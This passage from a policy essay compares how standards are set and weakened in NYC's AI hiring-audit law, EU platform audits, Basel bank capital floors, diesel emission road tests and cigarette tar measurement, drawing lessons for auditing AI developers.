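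Another late change lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women. They account for 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit that ratio. The exception has a sound statistical reason, since one decision can change a small group's ratio substantially. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The employer must still publish the omitted category's number of applicants and selection rate, which a determined reader could use to calculate the missing ratio.

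| Request | Who made it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Strike "or modify" from the definition | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Struck it |
| Cover any tool whose output is an important factor in a decision | CDT | Kept the narrower tests |
| Exclude automated searches of résumés | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Added no such exclusion |
| Let employers audit internally | Workday | Required an outside auditor |
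| Publish a general statement instead of the ratios | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Workday | Required the ratios |
| Stop testing combinations of race and sex | Workday | Required the tests |
| Replace the ratio of average scores | Institute for Workplace Equality | Replaced it, with a measure of its own choosing |

Industry therefore lost most of these arguments. But the one about scope mattered more than several of the others combined, because an employer whose tool falls outside the definition doesn't have to hire an auditor or publish any ratios.

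### Few reports, and mostly good ones

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the *Null Compliance* study, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit report.

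The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent notices by email or hidden a report where the students could not find it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

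The published reports were favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

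Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Those fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the study puts at a maximum of $547,500 a year. The city law has no pass mark, but the 0.8 guideline affects what employers are willing to publish. The results could also be favourable because employers with fairer tools were more willing to commission audits.

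The number of reports grew slowly. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The city did little to check employers that disclosed nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled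 complaints and reviewed compliance. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

An official reviewer applying the same law found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, which suggests that much of the problem lay in detection. A tougher department could therefore improve compliance without any change to the definition, but it could not require audits of the tools that the final rule left out.

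The law had some good effects. Auditors told Groves that the standard bias test was a success and that the law had led some companies to adopt broader responsible AI practices. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that, because of the law, it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

### The EU's platform audits

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms and search engines much broader duties. Under Article 34, they must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from their services. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, list four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to democratic processes, and other harms, such as gender-based violence or damage to public health.

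Article 37 requires an independent audit of each of these services at least once a year, and a separate 2023 Commission regulation governs how auditors carry it out. Groves describes the audits as checking whether a platform applies its content moderation policies. This check resembles an adherence audit, the kind Illinois will require of frontier AI developers. Deciding whether a platform has assessed its risks "diligently" is closer to an adequacy audit.

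The Act specifies what platforms must examine, including their recommendation algorithms, interface design, data practices and exposure to coordinated manipulation. But Terzis and colleagues find that it does not specify a method for assessing changing algorithmic systems and leaves organisations wide flexibility. Since no equivalent of the impact ratio exists for harm to democratic processes, the platform or the auditor has to decide what counts as a good enough assessment.

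An audit's result can depend on who sets the benchmark. Suppose two platforms each claim to deal promptly with illegal posts that users report. Platform A removes 92% of them within a day and has set its own benchmark at 90%. Platform B removes 96% and has set its benchmark at 98%. If the auditor applies each company's own benchmark, A passes and B fails, although B removes a larger share. Under a common benchmark of 95%, B passes and A fails.

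An auditor could avoid this by using the same benchmark for all its clients, but another firm might choose a different one, and a firm with an unusually strict benchmark could lose business. Terzis and colleagues worry that traditional auditors will erode important parts of the Act. They fear that the big audit firms' standard procedures, long chains of subcontractors and short deadlines will displace more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Standard procedures do, however, make it easier to compare platforms.

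The Act also gives outsiders a way to challenge a lenient benchmark. Article 40 lets regulators demand data from a platform and lets approved independent researchers obtain data to study systemic risks. If researchers found that most illegal posts still got hundreds of views before removal, they could argue that speed of removal was the wrong measure. New York's law gives researchers no comparable right to request an employer's underlying data, even when they find no audit report on its website.

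### Does someone have to supply a benchmark?

A company can have innocent reasons for writing the standard it is audited against. Legislators use broad terms because they cannot foresee every product, an auditor cannot test a broad term without making it specific, and the company knows its own system best. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a system should pass at 50%, 80%, 81% or some other level. A company that sets this level may be doing so because nobody else has.

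Neither a lack of benchmarks nor employers' superior knowledge forced New York to leave out a pass mark. A familiar threshold, a ratio of 0.8, had existed for 45 years when the law took effect, and employers already used it. The threshold is crude, and the city may have had good reasons not to turn a rule of thumb into a legal limit. But it could, for example, have required employers to investigate and explain any ratio below 0.8 without banning the tool.

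The need for clarity does not fully explain the narrower definition either. The Chamber was right that "modify" was vague, but it suggested that the city either delete the word or explain it. Explaining it would have resolved the uncertainty and kept more tools within the law.

The Institute for Workplace Equality's letter shows how a regulator can use industry knowledge more safely. The letter included the arithmetic behind its objection, so anyone could check it without trusting employers. The city then chose the replacement itself. A claim that only the company can verify deserves less weight, especially if accepting it would spare the company an audit.

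The innocent explanation is much stronger for the EU, because the law covers video services, online shops and search engines, which create different risks. A regulator that imposed one number on every platform at the start would probably choose badly. But the Commission could require platforms of the same type to report the same figures for a year, then use the results to set a minimum that the platforms did not write.

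## Bank capital: banks' own risk models and the floor placed under them

Bank regulators already have a standard calculation that the banks did not write, and the Commission would need one like it for platforms. In the 2000s, bank regulators let large banks replace the standard calculation with their own risk models. Those models often produced results that favored the banks, so regulators agreed on a minimum based on the standard calculation. Banks and governments have since argued over how high that minimum should be, when it should start and whether to have it at all.

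### What capital is and how much a bank must hold

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' investment and profits it has kept. A bank that has lent €100 million from €92 million of deposits and €8 million of capital can lose €8 million before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders often prefer the bank to have less capital, because the same profit on a smaller investment is a higher return. If the bank fails, depositors or taxpayers may bear part of the loss.

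A bank's required capital is a ratio multiplied by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these assets, the bank multiplies each loan or investment by a risk weight, a percentage that rises with the danger of loss. At a ratio of 8%, a €100 million loan with a 100% weight requires €8 million of capital, and the same loan with a 50% weight requires €4 million. The ratio is the threshold and the risk weights are part of the measure, so a bank with lower weights needs less capital even though the ratio is still 8%.

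The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, writes the international standards, which each country puts into its own law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into broad categories with fixed weights. An ordinary business loan counted at 100% whether the borrower was thriving or nearly bankrupt. Basel II, in 2004, let large banks calculate the weights from their own estimates if their supervisors approved the models.

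The probability of default is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year. The loss given default is the share of the money that the bank would lose if that happened. On a €100 million loan with a 1% probability of default and a loss given default of 45%, the bank's average loss would be €450,000 a year (€100 million × 0.01 × 0.45). Capital has to cover years much worse than the average, so the Basel formula aims at a loss that the bank should exceed only once in a thousand years.

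For a €100 million business loan with that loss given default and two and a half years to run, the formula gives these results:

| Probability of default the bank reports | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2 million |

A bank that reports a 0.5% probability of default when the true figure is 1% can hold about a quarter less capital. Halving its estimate of the loss given default would halve the requirement. Few borrowers default in a normal year, so it can take a long time to establish that an estimate was too low.

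### Evidence that banks reported too little risk

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between fixed weights and their own models. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used loan-level records from the German central bank to compare the default rates that banks estimated with the actual rates. The actual rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the estimates banks used for regulation. If a bank predicted that 1% of borrowers would default, for example, the actual figure would have been 1.5% to 2%.

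The period included the financial crisis, when even honest forecasts could have been too low. But the banks charged higher interest on loans they made under the model-based approach, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. Behn and colleagues also found that large banks' capital charges fell after the reform, and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted models.

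Loan syndicates allow a more direct comparison because several banks lend jointly to one company, and their estimates of its probability of default should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the estimates that banks in the same US syndicates reported to regulators, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern remained after they allowed for permanent differences between banks, such as some always being optimistic. It was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the most capital or is hardest to challenge.

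In the 2014 version of the study, Plosser and Santos put the difference in default probability at up to one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. For the loan in the table, reporting a default probability of 1% instead of 2% would reduce the required capital by €1.8 million.

The Basel Committee's own comparison, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), used supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks and 32 international banks' estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies. The Committee calculated that differences in the estimates could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one point. Two banks with identical assets and capital could therefore report ratios of 8% and 12%. In a companion exercise, the Committee had 15 banks measure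 the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolio, and their results also differed widely.

Disagreement alone does not prove bias, since two banks can honestly reach different estimates. The committee also attributed most of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their assets, and part of the rest to differences between national supervisors. The main evidence of bias therefore comes from the German defaults and the American loan syndicates.

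A bank that enters a falsely low risk estimate is gaming the test. But if the supervisor approves a model that systematically produces low estimates, the bias becomes part of the official measure, and even a careful second audit would miss it.

### How the output floor works

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. Banks may still use approved models, but they must also make the standard calculation, and their modelled risk-weighted assets may not count for less than 72.5% of the standard result:

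risk-weighted assets = the larger of the modelled result and 0.725 × the standard result

Suppose the standard calculation gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 100 and the bank's own model gives 55. The floor raises the bank's figure to 72.5. At a capital ratio of 8%, required capital rises from 4.4 to 5.8, an increase of almost a third.

Once a bank has reached the floor, more optimistic estimates don't lower its capital requirement any further, because a modelled result of 45 would also be raised to 72.5. But a bank whose model gives 95 can still reduce that figure by almost a quarter before reaching the floor. The floor therefore leaves room for some bias but limits how much capital a bank can save by it. Supervisors don't have to prove that a particular model is wrong, which would be slow and difficult when the bank knows its borrowers better than they do. This protection depends on banks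 not controlling the standard calculation, and a floor for AI developers would likewise depend on developers not controlling the calculation behind it.

### The objection that a floor penalises safe lending

Banks object that a uniform floor makes safe loans too expensive. Suppose a bank already at the floor can lend €100 million to either of two companies without credit ratings. Its model gives the safer company a risk weight of 30% and the riskier one 90%, but the standard weight for both is 100%.

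The model alone would require €2.4 million of capital for the safe loan and €7.2 million for the risky one. Under the floor, either loan adds €72.5 million to risk-weighted assets and requires €5.8 million of capital. The riskier company pays more interest, so the floor gives the bank a reason to prefer lending to it.

Some evidence supports this argument. In an interview published by IMFS, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, Vig explained that risk-based charges removed a distortion in Basel I, which had penalised banks for holding very safe assets. An earlier German study, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found that lending by banks with models followed the modelled default probabilities more closely than lending by other banks. Capital charges seem to affect which loans banks make, as the objection assumes.

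The objection also assumes that the models can distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. If the bank gave the first company a weight of 30% because it underestimated the risk, the floor removes an unjustified discount. Behn and colleagues concluded that the German reform had increased banks' overall credit risk, contrary to its purpose, and that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. Models can therefore also push banks towards riskier lending by making some risky loans look safe.

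None of these studies tested the output floor. Its effect probably varies between banks because it applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets. A bank with a mixture of safe and risky loans may stay above the floor and keep the benefit of its low modelled risk weights. A lender that makes only very safe mortgages is much more likely to fall below the floor, and has the strongest case against it.

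### Bargaining over the level and the start date

The 72.5% figure was negotiated. In 2016 the committee was considering a floor between 60% and 90%. American officials reportedly wanted about 75%, while France and Germany, whose large banks relied heavily on models, resisted going above 70%. The disagreement delayed the wider agreement for most of 2017, and the committee settled on the midpoint between 70% and 75%.

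The accord allowed countries to phase in the floor between 2022 and 2027. In 2020 the committee postponed both dates by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The EU started in 2025 and will reach the full level in 2030. For the bank with a standard result of 100 and a modelled result of 55, the EU schedule has this effect:

| Year | Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
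| 2025 | 50% | 55 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 55% | 55 | 4.4 |
| 2027 | 60% | 60 | 4.8 |
| 2028 | 65% | 65 | 5.2 |
| 2029 | 70% | 70 | 5.6 |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 5.8 |

The bank needs no extra capital until 2027, nine years after the agreement. The EU also lets banks cap the increase in their total risk-weighted assets at 25% until the end of 2029, which would reduce that year's requirement to 5.5.

EU legislators also loosened the standard calculation. Until the end of 2032, a bank may calculate its floor using a weight of 65% instead of 100% for a company without a credit rating, as most European companies are, if the bank's own model puts the probability of default at 0.5% or less. A €100 million loan to such a company then adds about €47 million to risk-weighted assets (0.725 × 65) instead of €72.5 million. This partly answers the objection about safe lending. But although the official floor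 remains 72.5%, its calculation now depends partly on the bank's own estimates, which the floor is supposed to limit.

Other countries also delayed. In January 2025 the UK moved its start date from 2026 to 2027, partly because of uncertainty about American plans. Mondo Visione, a financial news service, reports that the UK finalised its rules in January 2026, to start in 2027, but delayed the part on internal models for market risk by another year. Canada's regulator paused further increases to its floor in February 2025, after raising it to 67.5%.

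### The United States: from a floor to a cap

Current American rules restrict models more than the Basel floor does. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the largest banks calculate their requirements using both the standard method and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. A bank with a standard result of 100 and a modelled result of 55 would need capital against the 100, which is 8.0 at a ratio of 8%.

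In 2023 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a plan to adopt the remaining Basel rules. It would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, according to Banking Dive. The industry responded with what Risk.net's *Isda's Basel III playbook* calls "an extraordinary lobbying campaign". Barr's revised 2024 plan reduced the increase to 9%.

His successor, Michelle Bowman, took over in 2025, and the agencies published a new plan on 19 March 2026. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) estimates that the plan, together with related reforms, would lower the largest banks' requirements for common equity, the most dependable form of capital, by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion. These estimates do not all cover the same reforms, but a large planned increase had become a decrease. The Federal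 Reserve (2026) said that capital would still be substantially higher than before the financial crisis.

The 2026 plan is stricter than Basel on some models. It would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers default, and for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems. *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026), from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, notes that the ban for credit risk departs from the practice of other countries that follow Basel. A ban goes further than a floor because the bank's estimate no longer affects the result.

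For market risk, the danger that prices move against a bank's trading positions, the plan does the opposite. Banks could use approved models with no output floor. As Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, pointed out when he voted against the plan, the standard result would serve as a cap on the requirement. For a trading business with a standard result of 100, considered on its own, the two approaches compare as follows:

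| Modelled result | With the Basel floor | With the US cap |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 72.5 | 55 |
| 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

Under the US plan, a bank would keep the full benefit of a low modelled result and could ignore the part of a high one above 100, so it could only gain from the difference between its model's result and the standard one. Supervisors would still have to approve the models, and other parts of the plan are stricter. Jones Day reports that the plan would raise risk-weighted assets for market risk by about 20% overall.

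The industry welcomed the change. Scott O'Malia, ISDA's chief executive, wrote that the plan included several changes ISDA had advocated, and that removing the floor "eliminates one disincentive for the use of internal models". A floor does limit how much capital a model can save, so a bank may not build an expensive one. But with a floor of 72.5%, an approved model could still reduce the requirement by up to 27.5%.

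Barr counted more than 20 material ways in which the plan was weaker than the Basel standard. He allowed that each might be defensible on its own but thought that together they would make the rules much weaker. One disputed change, in a companion proposal, concerns the extra capital that the most interconnected banks must hold. This surcharge depends partly on a bank's short-term wholesale funding, which consists of large loans from financial institutions and investors that can quickly dry up in a crisis. In 2015 the Federal Reserve intended this funding to account for 20% of the scores that determine the surcharge. The share turned out to be about 30%, and the agency now wants to reduce it to 20%. Jones Day attributes the difference to poor initial data, which would make the change a correction. Barr argued that banks depended on this funding more than the agency had realised, so the risk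 was greater than it had thought.

Lobbying may not be the main cause of the reversal. The Trump administration, which took office in 2025, favoured lighter financial regulation, and Bowman has said she wants rules that reflect real risks more closely. But the industry campaigned against the stricter plan, and the replacement included changes it had requested, which is better evidence of influence than the reversal alone.

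The American plan also gave European banks a new argument for looser rules. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the EU and the UK, unlike the United States, apply the 72.5% floor to market risk as well. On the day the agencies announced the plan, Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that calls for similar treatment had already begun in Europe. Barr warned of a "race to the bottom" between countries. AI developers describe a similar race when they make their promises depend on what rivals do.

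In September 2026 Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman. The lawsuit alleges that Bowman broke the law by privately discussing the rules with banks during the public consultation (Price and Schroeder, 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). It cites a Bloomberg report that she told bank leaders to support the plan and stop asking for exceptions. If that report is accurate, she was in private contact with the banks but also resisting some of their demands. In November the Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

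Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected to complete the rules before the end of the year, according to *Lazít a Fed* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) covers the same testimony but says only that she expected to finish "shortly". Banks were still asking regulators to reconsider a new charge on unused credit lines that banks can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. They argued that the charge could force them to lend less, while regulators doubted that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis. Portfolio reports that bank executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the final text.

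## Car exhaust and cigarette tar: legal limits weakened through the test

The effect of emission limits, like that of minimum capital requirements for banks, depends on who controls the measurement. EU law limited diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar. While these limits were in force, manufacturers could lawfully sell cars and cigarettes that emitted more than twice as much in ordinary use.

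### The diesel limit and the laboratory

Nitrogen oxides are gases that form when an engine burns fuel at high temperature. They irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A 2007 EU regulation set the 80 mg/km limit as part of the Euro 6 standard, and a carmaker had to meet it before selling a new model. At first the test took place only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle.

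A fixed driving sequence makes results easy to repeat and compare, but it also lets engineers tune a car for that sequence. A car that emitted 70 mg/km in the test and 300 mg/km in traffic would have passed. Volkswagen went further, admitting in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised the laboratory test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. This was gaming rather than capture, because the software evaded the standard without changing it.

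Besides the rigged software, the laboratory tests themselves were a problem. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), a press release from the General Court of the European Union on a later lawsuit, explains that the EU introduced road tests partly because laboratory tests did not reflect how much cars really polluted.

### From 80 to 168, and then to 120

In the new test, portable equipment measures a car's exhaust while it drives on the road. DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains how the European Commission set the limit:

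road limit = laboratory limit × conformity factor

The Commission's 2016 regulation allowed cars to emit 168 mg/km on the road for a transitional period and 120 mg/km after that. Relative to the Euro 6 figure of 80 mg/km, these limits gave conformity factors of 2.1 and 1.5. A car that emitted 110 mg/km on the road would pass in both periods, although it exceeded the Euro 6 figure by more than a third.

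The Brussels Times' *European court backs Brussels over diesel emission limits* reports that carmakers lobbied for the allowance, and the trade publication Global Fleet wrote in *EU court says 110% NOx leniency for RDE test is illegal* that they had "succeeded in convincing the Commission". National governments also agreed to the limits, according to *EU diesel trial* (2018), a statement from the C40 network of cities. Green members of the European Parliament formally objected in 2016 but did not win the majority they needed, as their group recalls in *Ruling stops license to pollute*.

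The road test was still an improvement, even though its limit of 168 mg/km was looser than the figure in the law. A car that emitted 70 mg/km in the laboratory and 300 on the road would have passed under the old rules and failed under the new ones.

### What measurement error and lead time can justify

The Commission said it had multiplied the limit to allow for statistical and technical uncertainty. A carmaker shouldn't fail because of an instrument's error, and portable equipment in a moving car is less precise than laboratory instruments. Traffic and weather also differ from one drive to the next.

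Measurement error can justify an allowance only about as large as the error. If the equipment can be wrong by up to 30% in either direction, a car that emits exactly the legal limit of 80 mg/km could produce a reading of 104, so a test limit of 104 would keep every compliant car from failing. Under a test limit of 168, a car that emits 125 would also pass every time, because its reading could not exceed 163. A carmaker that knew this could design its cars to emit 125, well above the legal limit.

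Measurement error can also make a car look cleaner than it is. With the same equipment, a car that emits 200 mg/km could produce a reading of 140 and pass. A regulator that adds the whole margin to the limit resolves all the uncertainty in the carmaker's favor. It could instead repeat the test several times and average the results, which would reduce the random part of the error without raising the limit.

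The carmakers also argued that they needed time to adapt. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* describes the concession as extra time to adjust gradually to the new rules, granted after industry lobbying. The need for time explains the planned fall from 168 to 120 better than measurement error does, since nobody could know in advance that the instruments would improve by that much on schedule. The argument is also reasonable, because a company cannot redesign an engine in a few months, and a temporary allowance does less lasting damage than a permanent one.

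But carmakers had known the 80 mg/km limit since 2007. The General Court found that the 2007 regulation already required cars to meet it in real driving, even though the road test was new in 2016.

### A court annuls the limits and a higher court restores them

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued the Commission over the new limits. In December 2018 the General Court of the European Union ruled in their favour. It held that the Commission could decide how to test cars but could not change the Euro 6 limits, because they were an essential element of the 2007 regulation. The court added that even if technical difficulties justified some adjustment, a difference this large made it "impossible to know whether the Euro 6 standard is complied with".

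The court annulled only the limits and left the rules for conducting road tests in place. To avoid a legal vacuum, it kept the limits in force until 12 months after any unsuccessful appeal ended.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the EU's highest court dismissed the cities' case. A city can challenge an EU act of this kind only if the act directly affects its legal position (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The court found that EU law stopped governments from blocking the sale or registration of approved cars, but did not stop cities from restricting local traffic to reduce pollution. Because the cities could still keep dirty diesels off their streets, they had no standing to contest the limits.

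The Court of Justice never decided whether the Commission had been entitled to multiply the limit. The only court to consider that question ruled in 2018 that it had not, but the annulment never took effect. National governments and EU institutions can sue without showing that a rule directly affects them, but the governments had agreed to this one. Carmakers had no reason to object to a limit looser than the one set in law.

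### A machine that smokes cigarettes

EU law caps the smoke from one cigarette at 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. A laboratory measures all three with a machine that draws puffs from the cigarette and collects the smoke. The law requires the measurements to follow methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

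Smokers inhale more tar than the ISO machine measures, mostly because of tiny ventilation holes in the filter. On the machine, the holes stay open and let in air that dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover many of the holes, so the smoke is less diluted. Smokers also puff harder and more often than the machine does.

In a second method, the "intense" method that Canada introduced, laboratories seal the filter's ventilation holes. The settings below come from *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of Australian cigarettes. The last two rows show what those settings imply.

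| | ISO method | Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time from one puff to the next | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes | Open | Blocked |
| Smoke per minute from a cigarette without holes | 35 ml | 110 ml |
| Smoke per minute if open holes make each puff 80% fresh air | 7 ml | 110 ml |

The intense method draws about three times as much smoke per minute from the cigarette without holes, and almost 16 times as much from the heavily ventilated one. These figures are rough because a cigarette burns down sooner when the machine puffs harder, but they show how a manufacturer can cut the official reading by four-fifths without changing the tobacco.

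The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 cigarette brands with the intense method in 2018. Tar was 2 to 26 times each brand's ISO reading, nicotine 2 to 17 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 20 times. The differences were largest in brands with low official readings, mainly because their filters had the most ventilation. All but one brand exceeded the legal limits on this test.

Press reports have sometimes misread these multiples as multiples of the legal limit. DutchNews' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) says that tar can be up to 26 times the official norm, but RIVM was comparing each brand with its own ISO reading. A brand with an ISO reading of 1 mg and a multiple of 15 would produce 15 mg of tar, which is one and a half times the 10 mg limit. The French anti-smoking campaign Génération Sans Tabac makes the same mistake in the headline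 of *Tar levels in cigarettes fifteen times higher than legal limits*, but the article itself says that almost all the brands exceeded the limits by two to three times.

RIVM later tested every filter cigarette on the Dutch market with a similar method from the World Health Organization. RIVM's *Smokers inhale more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide* reports that all exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three met the limit for nicotine.

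### Who wrote the method

Tobacco companies did most of the technical work on ISO's cigarette standards through CORESTA, a research organisation set up by industry chemists in 1955. CORESTA developed and tested a method, then passed it to an ISO committee for approval. When the committee met in 1995, only nine of the 52 attendees came from national standards bodies or the committee's secretariat. Internal documents that had to be released after US lawsuits show that the companies valued this arrangement. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee called CORESTA "100% controlled by the industry" and put the industry's share of the ISO committee at about 80%. He advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then getting ISO to endorse it.

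A Philip Morris manager described the benefit in another memo that year. In 1990 the European Community, now the EU, had limited tar to 15 mg. Philip Morris had expected this since 1988 and assembled a team from 23 countries to harmonise national test methods. The resulting ISO method gave lower readings. The reading for Marlboro cigarettes sold in the Community fell from about 15.5 mg to about 14.5, below the limit, though the manager noted that "no product change ever took place".

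A dispute between two cigarette companies shows that competition could correct the test only in part. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold Barclay cigarettes as having 1 mg of tar. Four channels along the filter let air into the smoke, but smokers' lips partly closed them. With the channels blocked, the reading rose to 5 mg. Philip Morris complained that the standard test did not suit this design. British American Tobacco replied that smokers got more tar than the machine measured from every ventilated cigarette, including its rivals'. In 1989 the two companies settled, agreeing that CORESTA would develop a new test for filters with channels while conventional filters would keep the old one. Philip Morris had an interest in exposing the advantage Barclay gained from its channels, but not the advantage that its own ventilated cigarettes shared.

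Baker (2014) defends the standard in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, an article published by a tobacco research institute. He points out that a US government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, specified the first smoking-machine test in 1966, three years before CORESTA published a similar one. He also says that differences between national methods changed tar readings by about 10%, which gave laboratories a sound reason to harmonise the methods.

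Baker's history corrects the simplest version of the charge, that the industry invented the test on its own, but it does not rebut the Marlboro memo. A drop from 15.5 to 14.5 mg is well within Baker's 10%, so harmonisation could have been technically sensible and still have brought an unchanged cigarette under the limit. The memo shows that Philip Morris saw harmonisation as a way to deal with the new law.

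### The comparability defence

Baker mainly argues that a standard test is meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, not to predict what a person inhales. No two people smoke the same way, and one person's smoking varies from cigarette to cigarette. The Federal Trade Commission said in the 1960s that its test did not measure human intake.

No other single machine setting could represent every smoker. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO* (Pauwels, Boots and colleagues, 2020) reports that some people's puffing patterns produce more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide than even the intense method.

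The defence justifies having one standard test, but not leaving the holes open. In the table, the cigarette without holes delivers five times as much smoke as the ventilated one on the ISO machine (35 ml against 7). With the holes blocked, both deliver 110 ml. RIVM found the same pattern in real brands, which differed less under the intense method. A smoker who switched to a brand with a fifth of the tar on the ISO machine would therefore cut their tar intake by much less than four fifths. Baker says that people who switch to low-tar cigarettes make up for only part of the difference in the short term, so some reduction may remain.

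Legislators share the blame because they chose to base a legal limit meant to protect health on a test designed for ranking cigarettes. When the EU was preparing its 10 mg tar limit in 2000 and 2001, health groups warned that the ISO method was inadequate, but the EU used it for lack of another international standard. That excuse is weaker now. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* reports that ISO's standards include an intense method, published in 2018, in which all the filter's ventilation holes are blocked.

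### Eight years in the Dutch courts

In 2018 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, and 14 other groups asked the country's product safety authority, the NVWA, to enforce the tar limit using measurements that reflect how people smoke cigarettes. The NVWA refused because EU law prescribed the ISO method of measuring tar, and the foundation sued.

The court in Rotterdam referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2022. Its summary, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), describes a judgment that partly favoured each side. The judges held that the ISO method was valid and bound the manufacturers. The industry's participation at ISO did not invalidate the method, they found, because the international treaty on tobacco control does not forbid all participation by tobacco companies. They also declined to consider studies published after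 the EU adopted the law in 2014, so they did not take RIVM's measurements into account.

But the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so they did not bind the general public. If they did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court had to decide what method would properly measure emissions from a cigarette "consumed as intended". In November 2022 the Rotterdam court ruled that the ISO method did not do so, and gave the NVWA six weeks to start enforcing the limits.

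The government and the tobacco companies appealed. Trouw's *Zaak sjoemelsigaret mogelijk terug naar Europese hof* reports that lawyers for both argued at the hearing that manufacturers were following EU law, so there was nothing to enforce. The health ministry had some sympathy for the foundation but feared that tobacco companies would claim damages, according to Trouw's *Rechter buigt zich over omstreden gaatjes in filtersigaretten*.

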